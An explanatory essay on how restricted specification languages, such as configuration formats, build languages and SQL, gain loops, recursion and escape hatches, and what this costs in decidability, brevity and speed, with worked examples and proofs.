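# Expressiveness creep and escape hatches in restricted specification languages

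## What a restricted language forbids, and what that buys

A restricted language is a computer language designed so that it cannot express some computations. People use such languages to write configuration files, database queries, search patterns and models for planning software. The restriction lets a tool automatically answer questions about how a program behaves on every possible input. No tool can do that for every program in Python or C, because those languages are Turing-complete, which means that with unlimited memory and time they can express any computation a computer can perform.

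Many restricted languages have not stayed restricted. Some maintainers added loops, recursion and arithmetic until the language approached or reached general-purpose power, which is called expressiveness creep. Others added an escape hatch, a feature that lets a specification call code written in an unrestricted language. Adam Vartanian, a software engineer at Google, described expressiveness creep in *It doesn’t have to be Turing complete to be useful* (Increment, 2018). He says users find a small language convenient and start to use it for related tasks. They then want it changed to suit those tasks, and it eventually becomes a badly designed general-purpose language that can't be replaced because too many people depend on it. In his experience, most languages built for a single domain end up Turing-complete by default.

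Reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, also depends on a specification, called the reward function. An agent (the software in training) in state *s* takes an action *a* and receives a new state *s′* and a number, the reward, given by the reward function *r(s, a, s′)*. Training looks for a way of choosing actions that maximises the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Reward Machines* (2020) that someone must program the reward function even for an agent that acts in the real world, and that training methods then usually let the agent query the function but not inspect it. The programmer can write it in general code or in a restricted form such as a reward machine, a finite-state machine that gives rewards as labelled events arrive.

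### One task, written twice

The controller of a door reads a list of events, each of them *lock*, *unlock* or *open*. It must raise an alarm if somebody opens the door while the lock is on. The door starts out locked. As a finite-state rule, the whole specification is a table:

| Current state | on *lock* | on *unlock* | on *open* |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | locked | unlocked | alarm |
| unlocked | locked | unlocked | unlocked |
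| alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |

As a general program, it might look like this:

```
def alarm(events):
    locked = True
    i = 0
    while i < len(events):
        if events[i] == "lock":
            locked = True
        elif events[i] == "unlock":
            locked = False
        elif locked:
            return True
        i = i + 1
    return False
```

Both do the same job. Now consider three questions that a cautious owner of the door might ask.

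- **Termination:** does the rule always finish? The table needs one lookup per event, so 500 events take 500 lookups. The program finishes only because of the line `i = i + 1`. Without that line it runs forever on any list that begins with *lock* or *unlock*.
- **Equivalence:** do two versions agree on every input? Suppose a colleague rewrites the table with five states. A checker can run both tables side by side, starting from the pair of initial states and following every event from every pair it reaches. There are at most 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. If in none of them one table shows an alarm and the other does not, the versions agree on all of the infinitely many event lists.
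- **Reachability:** can this outcome ever occur? The checker follows the arrows from the starting state and sees whether *alarm* turns up.

A person can answer all three questions for the little program too, by reading it, but nobody can build a procedure that answers them for every program in the language. A question is decidable for a language if some procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program.

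Alan Turing proved that termination is undecidable for general programs. Suppose a checker could take any program and any input and correctly report whether the program finishes. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program P and runs the checker on P with P's own text as input. D loops forever if the checker reports that P finishes, and stops if the checker reports that P doesn't. Given its own text, D stops exactly when the checker reports that it doesn't, so the checker is wrong about D.

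Reachability and equivalence are undecidable too, because a checker for either could also decide termination. For any program P with a fixed input, we can write a program W that reads a list of events, runs P for as many steps as the list has entries, and raises the alarm if P has finished by then. W always finishes. It raises the alarm on some list exactly when P eventually stops, and it is equivalent to a program that never raises the alarm exactly when P runs forever.

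### The ladder of power

Computer scientists sort languages by what their programs can keep track of. Four levels cover most of the cases in which a restricted language has grown.

| Level | What a program may use | A decidable question | An undecidable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state | a fixed set of states | termination, equivalence and reachability | none of those three |
| Stack-based | states plus one stack | reachability | equivalence, if the machine may have a choice of moves |
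| Total | stored data, and only loops or recursion that are sure to end | termination (the answer is always yes) | equivalence, reachability |
| Turing-complete | unbounded loops or recursion | does it finish within 1,000 steps on this input? | termination |

A stack is a pile of symbols from which a program can read and remove only the top one. With a stack, a program can check that brackets match to any depth. No finite-state rule can do this, because it would need a separate state for every depth. Parser generators, which turn a grammar into a program for reading structured text, mostly work at this level. Vartanian's Increment article describes the result as a finite-state machine that can call itself, and warns that most such tools also let the user insert arbitrary code.

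A total language is one in which every program finishes. The usual way to get one is to allow only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start, and to forbid recursion or confine it to patterns that must end. The tradeoff is easiest to misjudge at this level, because on the strict definition a total language guarantees little beyond termination. The wrapper W needs only a loop of the permitted kind, which runs once per event in a list of known length, so any reasonably strong total language can express it. Equivalence and reachability are therefore already undecidable for such a language.

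Vartanian claims further benefits for languages below the Turing-complete level, including easier analysis by people and tools, but he says these benefits come from how people typically build such languages and do not all follow from the definition. His example is a tool that traces which inputs affected an output value. His claim seems right in practice, since such a tool can be useful without deciding equivalence.

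He also makes two points that designers tend to miss. Programs in a language that is not Turing-complete can still fail to terminate, as in a language whose only instruction is "loop forever". And removing features does not reliably make a language less expressive, because users can often rebuild the missing operation from the ones that remain.

### Two counters are enough

How little has to remain is clearest from the two-counter machine. It is a finite program with two whole-number counters, neither of which has an upper limit, and the program can only raise a counter by one, lower it by one, or test it for zero and jump accordingly. Here is a complete program for counters A and B:

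1. If A is zero, stop.
2. Lower A by one.
3. Raise B by one.
4. Raise B by one, then go back to line 1.

Started with A = 3 and B = 0, it goes round three times:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 0 |
| After one round | 2 | 2 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 4 |
| After three rounds | 0 | 6 |

On the next test of A it stops, after 13 executed lines, with twice the original number in B.

Doubling matters because a single number can encode a stack, and doubling that number pushes a 0. The encoding is a binary number whose first digit is a 1 marking the bottom of the stack and whose last digit is the top. The number 3, which is 11 in binary, is then a stack holding a single 1. Doubling the number and adding one pushes a 1. Halving it pops the stack, with the remainder giving the symbol that was on top and the quotient giving the rest of the stack. So the run above, which turned 3 into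 6 (binary 110), pushed a 0. Pushing a 1 next would give 13, and popping it would give back 6 with remainder 1.

Three counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite program and an endless tape, which it reads and writes one cell at a time. Splitting the tape at the current cell gives two stacks, and moving along the tape means popping a symbol from one stack and pushing it onto the other. Two counters hold the stacks as numbers, and the third is scratch space for doubling and halving them.

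Richard Lipton's *Minsky Did Theory* (2009) explains how two counters can simulate three, or any fixed number, using prime numbers. The first counter stores the values *a*, *b* and *c* as the single number 2^*a* · 3^*b* · 5^*c*, and the second is kept free. To raise *c* by one, the program multiplies the stored number by 5 by repeatedly lowering the first counter by one and raising the second by five, until the first is empty. For instance, with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 2, the stored number is 2 · 25 = 50, and raising *c* turns it into 250. To lower *c*, the program divides by 5 in the same way. To test whether *c* is zero, it moves the number across one unit at a time, using its position in the code to keep count modulo 5. If the remainder is not zero, *c* is zero.

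*Real time counter machines* credits Marvin Minsky with the first proof, in 1961. Lipton notes that one counter is not enough. A single counter is a stack with only one kind of symbol, and reachability is decidable for one-stack machines.

Two-counter machines are universal only for inputs in a special encoding. *HAKMEM* (Beeler, Gosper and Schroeppel, 1972), a memo of programming and mathematical notes from MIT, states that a two-counter machine which starts with a plain number N in one counter cannot produce 2^N, but can produce 2^(2^N) if it starts with 2^N. Schroeppel proved this in 1970. The encoding requirement does not make termination decidable, because anyone who wants to embed a Turing machine can choose the encoding. A restricted language that lets its users keep two unbounded whole numbers, change them by one, test them for zero and jump back is therefore Turing-complete, and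 its termination is undecidable. To prove a language Turing-complete, it is enough to show how to build these few instructions in it.

### The price of restriction is length

Restricting a specification language makes more questions about a specification answerable, but the main drawback is that users have to write longer specifications. Length can differ even between two notations with exactly the same expressive power.

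A finite-state machine can check whether the *k*-th symbol from the end of a text made of the letters *a* and *b* is an *a*. A deterministic machine, like the door table, has exactly one next state for each state and symbol. A nondeterministic machine can have several, and it accepts a text if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. For this rule, a nondeterministic machine needs *k* + 1 states. It can stay in its first state on any symbol or move to the second on any *a*. After that move, it reaches the accepting state by reading exactly *k* − 1 more symbols.

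The deterministic machine needs 2^*k* states. Any two different texts of length *k* differ at some position *i*. Appending the same *i* − 1 symbols to both puts that position *k*-th from the end, so the machine must accept one text and reject the other. It can do this only if the original texts left it in different states, so each of the 2^*k* texts needs its own state. For *k* = 3, the nondeterministic machine has 4 states and the deterministic one has 8. For *k* = 20, they have 21 and 1,048,576.

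The short form makes nothing undecidable. A tool can convert it into the long form and compare tables as before, though the long table may be very large. No one would write a million-row table by hand, so people ask for the short form.

For more expressive languages, the gap in description length can have no computable limit. Meyer and Fischer compared context-free (stack-based) grammars with deterministic finite-state machines for the same sets of texts. Any function that bounds how much longer the finite-state version can get could be used to solve the halting problem, so no such function is computable. The sets in their proof were finite, so each one did have a finite-state machine.

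Manuel Blum proved the corresponding result for total languages in *On the size of machines* (1967). Robert Harper, a programming languages researcher, restates it for programmers in his blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014). For any total language for functions on whole numbers, and any blow-up, say 2^(2^*n*), there is a function that the total language can express, but whose shortest program there exceeds its shortest program in a general language by that blow-up.

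One way to see why uses the same self-reference as Turing's argument. Call the total language L and the chosen growth function *f*. Write a general program that contains some number *m* and does the following on input *n*:

1. List all programs of L with at most *f(m)* characters.
2. If the list has an *n*-th entry, run that entry on *n* and return its result plus one.
3. Otherwise return 0.

Every program in L finishes, so this one does too. For each *n* on the list, its result on input *n* differs from that of the *n*-th listed program, so no L-program with *f(m)* characters or fewer computes the same function. L can still express the function, because it is a finite table of values followed by zeros. The general program consists of a fixed text plus the digits of *m*, so for large *m* it has fewer than *m* characters. L has no short program for the function because step 2 needs an interpreter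 for L, and no total language can express its own interpreter, as Harper also points out.

Nobody needs that particular function, and Harper concedes that the theorem guarantees only that a bad case exists. A designer may bet that no user will ever meet one. Harper replies with the example of the greatest common divisor. In a general language, one can compute it by subtracting the smaller number from the larger until one of them reaches zero. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (12, 18), (12, 6), (6, 6) and (0, 6), so the answer is 6. The sum of the two numbers falls at each step, which proves that the procedure ends. In Gödel's T, a small total language that logicians use, a function may call itself only on the number immediately below its argument. The subtraction procedure does not follow that pattern, and Harper calls the code needed to compute the divisor in T "rather painful". He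 says the difficulty arises because a total language forces the programmer to build the proof of termination into the program, while a general language keeps the two separate.

I think the example is better evidence of everyday pressure than the theorem, though it shows a much smaller penalty. The task is ordinary, and the restriction makes it awkward but not impossible.

The example is better evidence of everyday pressure than the theorem is, because it is an ordinary task, though the penalty in it is much smaller. The restriction makes the task awkward but not impossible.

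### Power, brevity and speed

Arguments about restricted languages often confuse what a language can express with how briefly it can express it and how fast its programs run. Languages can match in one of these respects and differ greatly in another. Deterministic and nondeterministic finite-state machines can express the same rules, but at very different lengths. A two-counter machine can compute anything Python can if its input is suitably encoded, but it is far too slow to be practical. A stack of 20 symbols, packed into powers of primes, becomes a number with more than 300,000 digits, which the machine moves from one counter to the other in steps of one.

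Restricting a language can make programs slower as well as longer. *Cost-Aware Type Theory* (Niu and Harper, 2020) describes what happens when programmers in Gödel's T use a library that imitates freer recursion. The code looks natural again, but it works through every smaller argument, including those the algorithm doesn't need. A procedure that repeatedly halves its input needs about 20 calls to get from a million to one, but with the library it does work for every number below a million. Harper grants that a better total language could allow halving directly, so the slowdown depends on which patterns of recursion the designer allows.

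Niu and Harper's system lets the programmer write general recursion and state a bound on the number of steps. Proving that the program stays within the bound also proves that it terminates. The code stays short and runs as fast as it should, but someone has to supply the proof, which the restricted language makes unnecessary.

Limiting a language's expressive power can also guarantee speed. A finite-state machine takes time proportional to the length of its input and a constant amount of memory, and the parsers that most parser generators produce take time at most proportional to the cube of the input's length, according to Vartanian's Increment article. A total language guarantees only that a program will finish, which may take too long to be practical.

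The distinction between shorthand and added power matters when a designer considers a feature request. A shorthand for "repeat exactly 20 times" makes finite-state rules shorter but adds no power, because a tool can always write the repetitions out. Every question that was decidable therefore stays decidable. No finite-state rule can express "repeat as many times as there were opening brackets", though it may look like a similar convenience to the user who asks for it.

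## Configuration files that acquired templates and loops

A configuration file holds settings that a program reads when it starts, such as the port a server listens on. Many begin as pure data in a format like YAML or JSON, which can express text, numbers, lists and named fields but no computation. Such a file has nothing to run, so a tool can check it just by reading it. But the same settings tend to recur, and each way of removing the repetition makes the file harder to check.

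### Three servers, written five ways

Suppose a team runs three web servers and lists them in YAML:

```
servers:
  - name: web-1
    version: "1.9"
    memory_gb: 8
    port: 443
  - name: web-2
    version: "1.9"
    memory_gb: 8
    port: 443
  - name: web-3
    version: "1.9"
    memory_gb: 16
    port: 443
```

A tool can check that every port is a number in the allowed range, that no two servers share a name, and that the three servers need 32 GB of memory in total. It can also change the memory of web-2 and save the file. But upgrading them all takes three edits, and a reader has to search for the 16 that makes web-3 different.

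The team replaces the repeated values with variables, writing `version: "${version}"` and `port: ${port}` and defining each value once, so an upgrade now takes one edit. But an ordinary YAML reader parses `${port}` as text, so the port check can run only after another tool fills in the values. This loss is small, because simple substitution always finishes and the file still lists all three servers.

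**A text template.** The entries still repeat the same four lines, so the team writes them once and has a script fill them in for each server:

```
  - name: {{ name }}
    version: {{ version }}
    memory_gb: {{ memory }}
    port: {{ port }}
```

The template has no quotation marks around the version, so its output contains `version: 1.9`, which YAML treats as a number. Nobody notices because the number still prints as 1.9. When the team upgrades to version 1.10, YAML reads it as the number 1.1, and the servers ask for the wrong release. In the original file, before templates were added, a rule that versions must be text would have caught the mistake as soon as somebody typed it. Now the rule applies only to the output, after the template has run.

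The developers of Jsonnet, a configuration language from Google, criticise text templates because a template engine treats the file it generates as plain characters. The engine therefore can't help the author avoid syntax errors in that file, and the author has to find them by examining the output.

**A loop.** The script still fills in the template once per server, from a list. A loop with a counter removes the list:

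```
{{ for n in 1 to count }}
  - name: web-{{ n }}
    version: "{{ version }}"
    memory_gb: {{ if n == 3 }}16{{ else }}8{{ end }}
    port: {{ port }}
{{ end }}
```

Thirty servers now take no more lines than three. But the server names are no longer in the file, so a search for "web-2" finds nothing. No line belongs to web-2 alone, so a tool can't change that server's memory, and somebody has to add another condition instead.

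Finally, the team switches to a general-purpose language and writes a Python program that queries the cloud provider for its open data centres and creates a server in each. The team no longer has to maintain the count by hand, and it gains functions, a debugger and a testing framework. But it loses the guarantees that the program will finish and that every run will produce the same servers.

At every stage the team can still run the specification and check the output. *Configuration Specifics*, a chapter of Google's workbook for engineers who run production systems, recommends that a tool evaluate the configuration and check the resulting data for missing fields or out-of-range values before it touches any outside system. This restores all the checks on the original file, but only for one output. It can't show whether other input values would produce a server without a port. That may not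 matter to the owner of three servers, but it probably should matter to the maintainer of a template that hundreds of teams use.

### How real tools got their loops

HashiCorp's Terraform sets up machines and networks from files written in the HashiCorp Configuration Language (HCL). Up to version 0.11, users made several copies of a resource by giving it a `count`. Harvey (2019), in *Adventures in the Terraform DSL, Part III*, describes how they combined it with the functions `length()` and `element()` to build one resource for each item in a list. Google's chapter uses a `count` field on a virtual machine as an example of how programming features "creep through the back door". The field is an instruction to make more machines rather than a property of one, and something outside the data has to carry it out.

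A fixed count was soon not enough. In July 2018 HashiCorp previewed new features for cases where an expression decides how many resources there should be. They arrived in stages:

| Version | Date | What users could now repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | May 2019 | values, with `for` expressions, and nested sections of a resource, with `dynamic` blocks |
| 0.12.6 | 2019 | whole resources, with `for_each` |
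| 0.13 | August 2020 | modules (reusable groups of resources), with `count` and `for_each` |

Laemmert's *A 2nd Tour of Terraform 0.12* gives the date of version 0.12, and HashiCorp's release notes (2020) give the date of 0.13. Harvey says the `for` expressions follow Python's list comprehensions. In *Adventures in the Terraform DSL, Part VII* (2019), he was also pleased to get `for_each` on resources because he often used the equivalent in Puppet, an older configuration tool that had offered it since 2011.

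These loops do less damage than the text loop above. With `for_each`, an engineer can write the three servers as `{ web-1 = 8, web-2 = 8, web-3 = 16 }`, which keeps their names and memory sizes in the file. Each loop runs over a finite collection, so the new features don't by themselves make HCL Turing-complete. How much a tool can determine from the file depends on where the collection comes from. In the sample code of HashiCorp's *Announcing Terraform 0.12*, a `dynamic` block loops over settings fetched from Consul, a separate key-value store. That loop is certain to end, but nobody can tell from the file which settings the server will get.

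Adding the features late also created compatibility problems. HashiCorp warned that the changes in 0.12 would break some existing files, though after analysing a large collection of public configurations it expected them to affect only a small percentage of users.

Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a cluster of machines, has no configuration language of its own. It accepts plain data, which users normally write as YAML, and writers at Google are glad that its designers didn't add even an improvised language. Users found one in Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes that generates the YAML from text templates written in Go's template language. A Helm package, called a chart, includes a file of values that users can set.

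Grafana objects, in the design document for its tool Tanka, that a chart can provide only what its author anticipated. The obvious remedy is to add another option. *Heptagon of Configuration* describes how options accumulate until nearly every setting is a slot in the template and reusing the template saves little work. Keeping the core format plain therefore didn't stop the growth, but it confined the growth to a separate tool, and Kubernetes can still check the data it receives.

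Other infrastructure tools have added loops. Ansible, which configures servers, allows `loop` and `when` fields inside its YAML. Amazon's CloudFormation used JSON templates, which Tiwari (2014), in *Jsonnet*, described as close to unmanageable for large systems because of their size. CloudFormation now has a loop construct called `Fn::ForEach`. Pulumi and Amazon's Cloud Development Kit (CDK) let engineers describe infrastructure in general-purpose languages such as Python and TypeScript. The CDK turns that program into a CloudFormation template, so a team can still inspect plain data before Amazon builds anything.

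### The configuration complexity clock

The programmer Mike Hadlow, in *The Configuration Complexity Clock* (2012), imagines a team going through all these stages and ending up where it began. At twelve o'clock, the team writes every value into the code of a small application. By two, it has moved the values that change into a configuration file, so that it can alter them without rebuilding the application. By four or five, the file has groups and hierarchies of values and needs a schema, a formal description of which fields may appear where.

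At six o'clock, the team installs a business rules engine with a graphical interface. It hopes non-technical staff will use it, but only some of the developers can. The engine can't express certain conditions, so by nine the team has written its own language. This works for some months, but the language has few tools and is hard to debug. After some embarrassing mistakes, every change to its files goes through a full release cycle. At twelve o'clock, someone remarks in the pub that they are hard-coding everything again, in a much worse language.

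Hadlow says he has never seen an organisation go all the way round the clock, although he has seen plenty reach five, six or seven o'clock, so the model is partly extrapolation. He advises that above a certain complexity, hard-coding may be the least bad choice, because the team already has a general-purpose language and could make its builds and releases faster instead.

Two readers raised good objections under the post. Graham Poulter pointed out that hard-coding suits values that change over time, but not values that differ between places where the same program runs. In the example above, web-3 needs more memory than web-1 today, and faster releases won't remove that difference. A team that hard-coded such values would have to maintain a separate version of the source for each variant.

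Jonathan Gilbert described a format that seems to have no position on the clock. The main configuration file of FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, looks like a list of names and values but is a script. On his server, one of its lines runs a program he wrote to generate a setting. Beginners can treat the file as data and experts can compute whatever they like, so nobody needs to extend the format. But because the file has been a script from the start, tools have never been able to rely on it being data.

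### From copying to complexity

Google's chapter describes one reason teams move along the clock even when every step looks sensible. Teams first face "replication toil", the work of keeping many near-copies in agreement, and respond by building a framework or adopting a configuration language. Once they no longer have to maintain the copies, the project and its configuration grow faster, and the team runs into "complexity toil", the work of dealing with automation that behaves in unexpected ways. This typically happens in organisations with ten or more engineers.

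Google's chapter also reports that the company built several configuration systems lacking properties it now considers critical, and that over time configuration changes tend to become the main cause of outages. In the talk *Configuration Languages Are the Bane of Our Existence*, Komkoff (2024), an engineer with 17 years in this kind of work, describes configuration turning into an untyped program with no tests and asks whether teams could go back to simple lists of settings. Neither source counts defects at each stage, so they explain why engineers complain, but not how much more often a loop fails than a static file.

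One could also use the same history to argue for starting with a powerful language. If users will extend a weak language anyway, the result may be harder to understand than a powerful language would have been. In Chef, another tool for configuring servers, a Ruby program can fill in a template written in ERB, a text template language, to produce an XML file. Each of the three languages has its own rules for special characters. A password with an ampersand is ordinary text in Ruby but makes the XML invalid unless the template's author remembered to convert the symbol. An engineer has to follow the settings through all three languages to work out what the server will do.

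Google agrees that improvised languages turn out more complex, and usually less expressive, than designed ones. It recommends adopting an existing configuration language, even if it seems too powerful, and limiting its use with a style guide. *The 5 Levels of Configuration Languages* recommends the lowest level of power that will do the job, but concedes that the choice is hard because nobody knows what the job will require later. A team that chooses too little power may have to add templates later, but choosing too much makes files harder to check from the first day. A style guide only partly solves the checking problem, because a tool can't assume that everyone followed it.

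### Languages designed to stop midway

Several groups have tried to offer functions and variables without all the drawbacks of a general program. They disagree about what to leave out.

Jsonnet began in 2014 as a side project at Google. Google's *Jsonnet* (2015) presents it as an alternative to languages that become unwieldy as they gain features. It extends JSON with variables, functions, conditions and imports. Its output is always valid JSON, and a version stored as text comes out in quotation marks, so the mistake with version 1.10 could not happen in the same way. Jsonnet is also hermetic, meaning a program produces the same data whenever and wherever it runs. It can't look up the time or contact the network.

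Jsonnet doesn't ban recursion, however, and it is Turing-complete. This program calls itself forever:

```
local f(x) = f(x + 1); f(0)
```

Jsonnet's *Language Design* defends the decision not to guarantee termination. Like Harper, it argues that restricting recursion makes some programs hard to write, and that termination proofs are extra work. Neither measure would keep a program from using too much time or memory. *The 5 Levels of Configuration Languages* mistakenly lists Jsonnet as a total language. The mistake is easy to make because nearly all configuration programs finish quickly.

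Dhall's designers, by contrast, chose not to make the language Turing-complete. They describe it as JSON with functions, types and imports. Gonzalez (2020) writes in *Dhall* that the project started as an academic exercise to find out whether people would tolerate this restriction in programmable configuration files. Dhall's developers credit the restriction with stronger safety guarantees and better tools.

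For ordinary configuration, hermetic evaluation seems more useful than guaranteed termination. A team that runs its own files can interrupt a program that hangs, but it can't easily debug one that gives different results on different machines. Guaranteed termination matters more when a service runs configuration from strangers, but even then, Google's published advice is to run it in a separate process with resource limits.

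CUE's developers think that the main problem lies elsewhere, in overriding. In Jsonnet an author typically writes a base template and then replaces some of its fields, and after several layers of replacement it is hard to see where a value came from. CUE combines statements instead of replacing them, and the order makes no difference. For example:

```
servers: [string]: port: 443
servers: "web-3": port: 8443
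```

The first line gives every server port 443. The second conflicts with it, so CUE reports an error instead of silently overriding the first. To make an exception for web-3, the author has to loosen the general rule. A reader who sees the first line therefore knows that it holds for every server, without opening any other file. CUE's developers acknowledge that this reduces flexibility.

They support their case with the history of GCL, the Google language that influenced both Jsonnet and CUE. GCL was introduced with a promise of advanced tools, but the tools never appeared because inheritance, its mechanism for overriding, made them intractable. This account comes from competitors, though they trace their own language to GCL. They also say that CUE can check whether every configuration that fits one schema also fits another. Validating a single output can't show this, and the maintainer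 of a widely used template needs to know it before changing the template.

### Google's build files go backwards

Google's build system moved the other way, from a general language to a restricted one. Bazel's *Design of Skylark* (2017) explains that Blaze, the internal system that later became Bazel, began in 2006 with a simple reader for BUILD files, which describe how to assemble a program. The reader handled only function calls, assignments and list comprehensions. When a file contained anything else, Blaze first ran it through the Python interpreter, then read the simplified result.

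Developers could then write whatever shortcuts they liked. But the Python step caused problems with maintenance, speed and safety, and it made other tools harder to build, since even Blaze couldn't read the files directly. Google eventually replaced it with Skylark, a language that looks like Python but can't read the clock or access outside files. Google kept Python's syntax so it could migrate its existing code. Skylark was renamed Starlark in 2018.

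Starlark has no `while` loops and forbids recursion. A `for` loop works on a copy of its list, so code inside the loop can't prolong it by extending the list. According to Bazel's *Starlark Language*, BUILD files also can't contain function definitions. Authors put functions in separate extension files, which leaves the BUILD files close to plain data.

Buck's *Skylark* describes the same reversal in another build system. Buck's users had written build files in a Python-based language, and at scale Buck was slow to read them and builds gave different results on different machines. Its developers tried to isolate the Python code but couldn't isolate it well enough. They also couldn't fully automate the move to Skylark, so Buck supported both languages, and each file could specify its language on the first line. Users had to replace each `while` loop with a `for` loop that had a reasonable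 iteration limit, then check that the work had finished within that limit.

The restriction still frustrated people. Johnston (2016) asked on Bazel's mailing list, *Why is recursion not allowed in skylark?*, and Jon Brandvein replied that the ban kept extensions from becoming too complicated and using too much computation. The next year Matthew Woehlke wrote in the same thread that he wanted to remove a prefix from a file path, where `*` in the prefix stands for any one folder and `**` for several. His natural solution was a function that calls itself on the rest of the path. Because he couldn't do that, he made a second copy of the function for the first to call, and supported only one `**` per prefix.

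László Csomor, a Google engineer, answered that such patterns need only a finite-state machine. He then spent a couple of hours on a version without recursion and gave up before finishing it. A fairly short solution does exist. It keeps a list of every position in the pattern that the match could have reached, and updates the list for each folder in the path. This takes only two bounded loops, which together simulate a nondeterministic machine like the one in the previous section. Woehlke's task could therefore be done in the language, but it required a technique that didn't occur to either engineer.

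Woehlke replied that being able to avoid recursion does not make avoiding it desirable. He would have preferred a built-in function for the job, which Bazel's maintainers could write in Java. That would have met his need without giving every user recursion.

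## How SQL gained recursion

Bazel's ban on recursion made Woehlke's path function awkward to write, but bounded loops were still enough. Early users of relational databases, which store data in tables, faced a stricter limit. Given a table of staff and their managers, they could not ask for everyone below a certain manager, at every level, because no single query in the language underneath SQL can find them for every company.

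That language is relational algebra, which Edgar Codd developed at IBM. Each of its operations takes one or two tables and returns a table. A query can select rows, keep some of the columns, join two tables on matching values, combine the rows of two tables, or subtract one table from another. In 1972 Codd showed that the algebra has the same expressive power as relational calculus, a version of first-order logic. People then called any language with at least this power "complete". In *Relational Queries Computable in Polynomial Time* (1982), Immerman considers the term misleading because the algebra can't express many interesting queries.

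Here is a company of five, in a table called `staff`:

| name | boss |
|---|---|
| Ada | (none) |
| Ben | Ada |
| Cho | Ada |
| Dev | Ben |
| Eve | Dev |

Selecting the rows where the boss is Ada gives Ben and Cho. Joining the table to itself once gives Dev, the only person two levels down, and a second join gives Eve. Combining the three results gives the right answer for now. But if Eve hires someone, the query misses the new person until its author adds another join, because a query contains a fixed number of joins and a chain of managers can have any length.

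### Why clever queries don't help

Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1979 that relational calculus can't express transitive closure, the general form of the manager question. The transitive closure of a table of direct links is the table of all pairs connected by a chain of links. Counting joins is the main idea of the proof, but it isn't enough on its own, because a query can also subtract tables and might detect a long chain indirectly.

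*First Order, Fixpoint, and While*, a textbook chapter on query languages, uses a game to prove that queries built from "there is" and "for every" conditions can't compute transitive closure. A query that could compute it could also check whether a network is connected. The game compares a connected network, one ring of 2*n* people, with a disconnected one, two rings of *n* people each. In each round, Spoiler picks a person in either network, and Duplicator picks a person in the other. After *r* rounds, Duplicator wins if the people picked in one network have the same direct links among themselves as their counterparts in the other. To win, Spoiler would have to pick out a whole path between two people who are far apart. If the rings are large enough, *r* picks are too few for this, so Duplicator can always win. The chapter proves that in this case no query that nests its conditions at most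 *r* deep can distinguish the two networks, so any such query is wrong about whether one of them is connected.

Leaving recursion out of SQL had benefits. Torsten Grust, a database researcher, points out in his lecture slides *Advanced SQL* that SQL without recursion always terminates, and that a query over a table of *r* rows and *c* columns takes at most on the order of *r^c* time and space. The textbook chapter attributes part of the success of relational databases to computers' ability to evaluate these queries efficiently.

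*Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of accidental programming languages, mentions another benefit, which is that a database's optimiser can replace a query with an equivalent one that runs faster. The optimiser does this by applying safe rewriting rules, such as filtering rows before a join instead of after it. A theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no procedure, including the optimiser's, can decide equivalence for all pairs of relational algebra queries.

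### From CONNECT BY to WITH RECURSIVE

Database vendors added their own ways to follow a hierarchy. In Oracle's, the manager query looks like this:

```
SELECT name FROM staff
START WITH boss = 'Ada'
CONNECT BY PRIOR name = boss;
```

The second line chooses the first rows. The third moves from each row already found to the rows that name that person as boss. PuppyGraph's *Recursive SQL*, a guide from a vendor of graph-query software, dates the feature to the late 1970s. It describes `CONNECT BY` as a proprietary black box, structurally different from the rest of SQL. IBM experimented in the 1980s and 1990s with a named subquery that could refer to itself, and the SQL:1999 standard adopted that idea as `WITH RECURSIVE`:

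```
WITH RECURSIVE below(name) AS (
    SELECT name FROM staff WHERE boss = 'Ada'
  UNION
    SELECT staff.name
    FROM staff JOIN below ON staff.boss = below.name
)
SELECT name FROM below;
```

Bamberg and Grust (2025) explain in *USING KEY in Recursive CTEs* how a database runs a recursive query. The part above `UNION` runs once. The part below it then runs repeatedly, each time reading only the rows from the previous round, which make up the working table. A separate union table collects all the results.

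| Round | Working table | Matching rows of `staff` | Union table afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (empty) | Ben and Cho, whose boss is Ada | Ben, Cho |
| 1 | Ben, Cho | Dev, whose boss is Ben | Ben, Cho, Dev |
| 2 | Dev | Eve, whose boss is Dev | Ben, Cho, Dev, Eve |
| 3 | Eve | none | no change, so the query stops |

If a clerk mistakenly enters Eve as Ada's boss, the query finds Ada in round 3 and Ben and Cho again in round 4. `UNION` discards rows already in the result, so the query stops there, with Ada listed as her own subordinate. `UNION ALL` keeps duplicates, so the query would never stop.

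### Recursion that always ends

Recursion doesn't have to make a language Turing-complete. Datalog, a query language that database theorists study, shows how much a language can gain from recursion while still guaranteeing termination. Two rules define the manager relation:

```
below(X, Y) :- reports_to(X, Y).
below(X, Y) :- reports_to(X, Z), below(Z, Y).
```

Under the first rule, X is below Y if X reports to Y. Under the second, X is below Y if X reports to somebody who is below Y. The database applies the rules until they yield nothing new. Datalog rules can only combine values that the database or the program already contains, so five names allow only 25 possible pairs. Every round except the last adds at least one pair, so the process ends after at most 26 rounds. In general, a relation with *a* columns over *n* values can hold at most *n^a* rows. For a fixed program, this number is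 a polynomial in the size of the data, and so is the total work.

Immerman proved that the converse holds when the values in the database have an order. Relational calculus plus this kind of recursion can then express exactly the queries that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Immerman notes that Vardi (1982) discovered the result independently in *The Complexity of Relational Query Languages*. Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues report in *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming* that a slight extension of Datalog also expresses exactly these queries.

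The proof that the language can express all of them works by filling in a table of a Turing machine's run. Each row gives a time, a position on the tape and the symbol there. A symbol depends only on the symbols at the same position and its two neighbours one step earlier, so a recursive rule can compute each step from the one before. The order on the values supplies the numbers for times and positions. For example, ten values taken three at a time can represent the numbers 0 to 999, enough for a thousand steps. A query with more columns can count further, but each query has a fixed number of columns, so it can simulate only a polynomial number of steps.

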